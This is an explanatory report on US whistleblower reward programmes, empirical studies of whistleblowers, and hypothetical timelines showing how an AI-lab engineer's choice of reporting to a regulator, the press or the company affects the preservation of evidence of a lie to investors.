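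An employee does not necessarily benefit when a company confesses. The Department of Justice's reward programme pays a share of forfeited assets after a successful prosecution, so if the department declines to prosecute the company, the employee could receive less or nothing. Awards are also discretionary. The programme's subjects include fraud against the United States, which fits the false invoices much better than the lie to private investors. A July 2026 revision made it easier for people who might qualify for another agency's programme to receive an award, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants*.

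### The October 2026 directive

On October 1, 2026, Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald issued Directive 26-12, ordering the Justice Department's new fraud division to design incentives for whistleblowers. The directive set no payments, but the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which followed on October 20, pays between $10,000 and $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in Eurasia Review as *Justice Department Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program To Combat Fraud*.

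The Justice Department can pay a whistleblower soon after it files charges, without waiting for a conviction. National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes* describes a three-year pilot in which whistleblowers must volunteer original information in writing and cooperate with prosecutors. They may also qualify for a larger award later if the case produces substantial penalties.

Few AI insiders are likely to qualify. The programme covers health care fraud and fraud on programmes or benefits run by eight federal agencies, so the engineer could not use it to report a false statement made to investors. The agencies include the Department of War, so an employee whose lab lied to get money from one of its programmes might have a claim. However, the department's stated priorities are hospices, home health care, day care and special services.

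The programme gives the people it covers less reason to wait for the company. National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* predicts that more employees will go directly to the government. Companies may respond by rushing their own investigations, which experts in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* warn could backfire. A company that reports after two weeks may not yet know which employees were involved. That risk doesn't justify a long delay, though, because taking four months gives the people responsible more time to hide what they did.

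### What studies of whistleblowers show

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, and recorded 58 facts about each case from interviews, news articles and academic work.

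Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their final report, at least 83% had reported outside it. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases. The range reflects missing information about some cases. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

These figures support the idea that many people go outside after an internal report fails to solve the problem. They don't show how often internal reports succeed. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only successful, well-known whistleblowers, and people rarely become well known when a manager quietly fixes the problem they reported. The retaliation rate may also be higher than usual, since a dramatic dismissal attracts attention.

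*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matched US government records of employees' allegations with enforcement actions over false financial reporting. Cases with a whistleblower had higher penalties for companies and employees, and longer prison sentences for executives. An earlier draft of the paper put the differences at roughly $93 million for companies, $56 million for employees and 27 months in prison.

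Regulators also began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. This suggests a tip can help preserve evidence, but it doesn't show that the whole case finished sooner. The results are associations, because the researchers could not assign whistleblowers to companies at random. They adjusted for many differences between cases, but employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract larger penalties even without their help.

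Neither study isolates the effect of going public first, and no other study appears to either. Beri and Baker count journalists and regulators together as external recipients, while Call and colleagues compare cases with and without whistleblowers. A direct test would need similar cases in which some people went first to a regulator and others to the press. Such cases would be hard to collect because agencies keep many tips secret and people often choose the press when they expect a regulator to fail. Claims that publicity usually helps or ruins an investigation therefore rest on individual cases and reasoning about incentives.

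### Three timelines for the engineer

Suppose the engineer's private lab shows investors the false presentation on February 1. Executives discuss the missing test in chat messages that day. The lab's software deletes chats after 90 days and test logs after 180, so the messages will disappear on May 2 and the log on July 31. The engineer discovers the lie on March 1.

Suppose the engineer goes to the regulator first, writing to the SEC on March 1 and telling nobody at the lab. The lab doesn't know about the tip, so the tip creates no duty to keep the messages or the log. SEC staff can interview former employees in secret, but if they wait until June to contact the lab, the messages may be gone, and the lab may have done nothing wrong by deleting them. If they demand the records on April 20, the lab learns of the inquiry and must keep both the messages and the log. The engineer can make an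 earlier demand more likely by including the deletion schedule in the tip.

**Press first.** The engineer speaks to a reporter on March 1. The reporter asks the lab for comment on March 18 and publishes on March 20, so the lab learns of the allegation two days before the public and probably before any investigator. It should expect a lawsuit from investors or the SEC and must suspend deletion while the messages still exist. An executive who erased them that night could face prosecution, but investigators would first have to discover that the messages had existed, and the engineer might be the only person willing to tell them.

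**Company only.** The engineer sends a written complaint to the lab's hotline on March 1. The lab now knows the allegation and perhaps who made it, but no one outside the lab does. The complaint should trigger the lab's duty to preserve evidence if it makes a lawsuit reasonably foreseeable, but the lab itself judges whether it does. If the engineer waits until August 10 to contact the SEC, the messages and the log may both be gone. The written complaint would then be the best evidence that the lab should have kept them.

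| | Regulator first | Press first | Company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the lab know in early March? | Nothing | Nothing until the reporter calls on March 18 | The allegation, and possibly the engineer's identity |
| What must it keep? | Nothing because of the tip, until it learns of the inquiry or has another reason to expect a lawsuit | Probably all records about the test and presentation, from March 18 | The same records, if the complaint makes a lawsuit reasonably foreseeable |
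| What is the main threat to the evidence? | Routine deletion before the SEC contacts the lab | Deliberate deletion or coordinated accounts before investigators arrive | Either kind of deletion, with nobody outside to notice |

In the third timeline, the lab's duty to keep records would be clearer if it fired the engineer on March 2, because it should then expect a retaliation claim. It should keep records about the dismissal, including any that show whether the complaint was true. The SEC would have almost five years left to seek a penalty, but only two months before the executives' messages disappeared.
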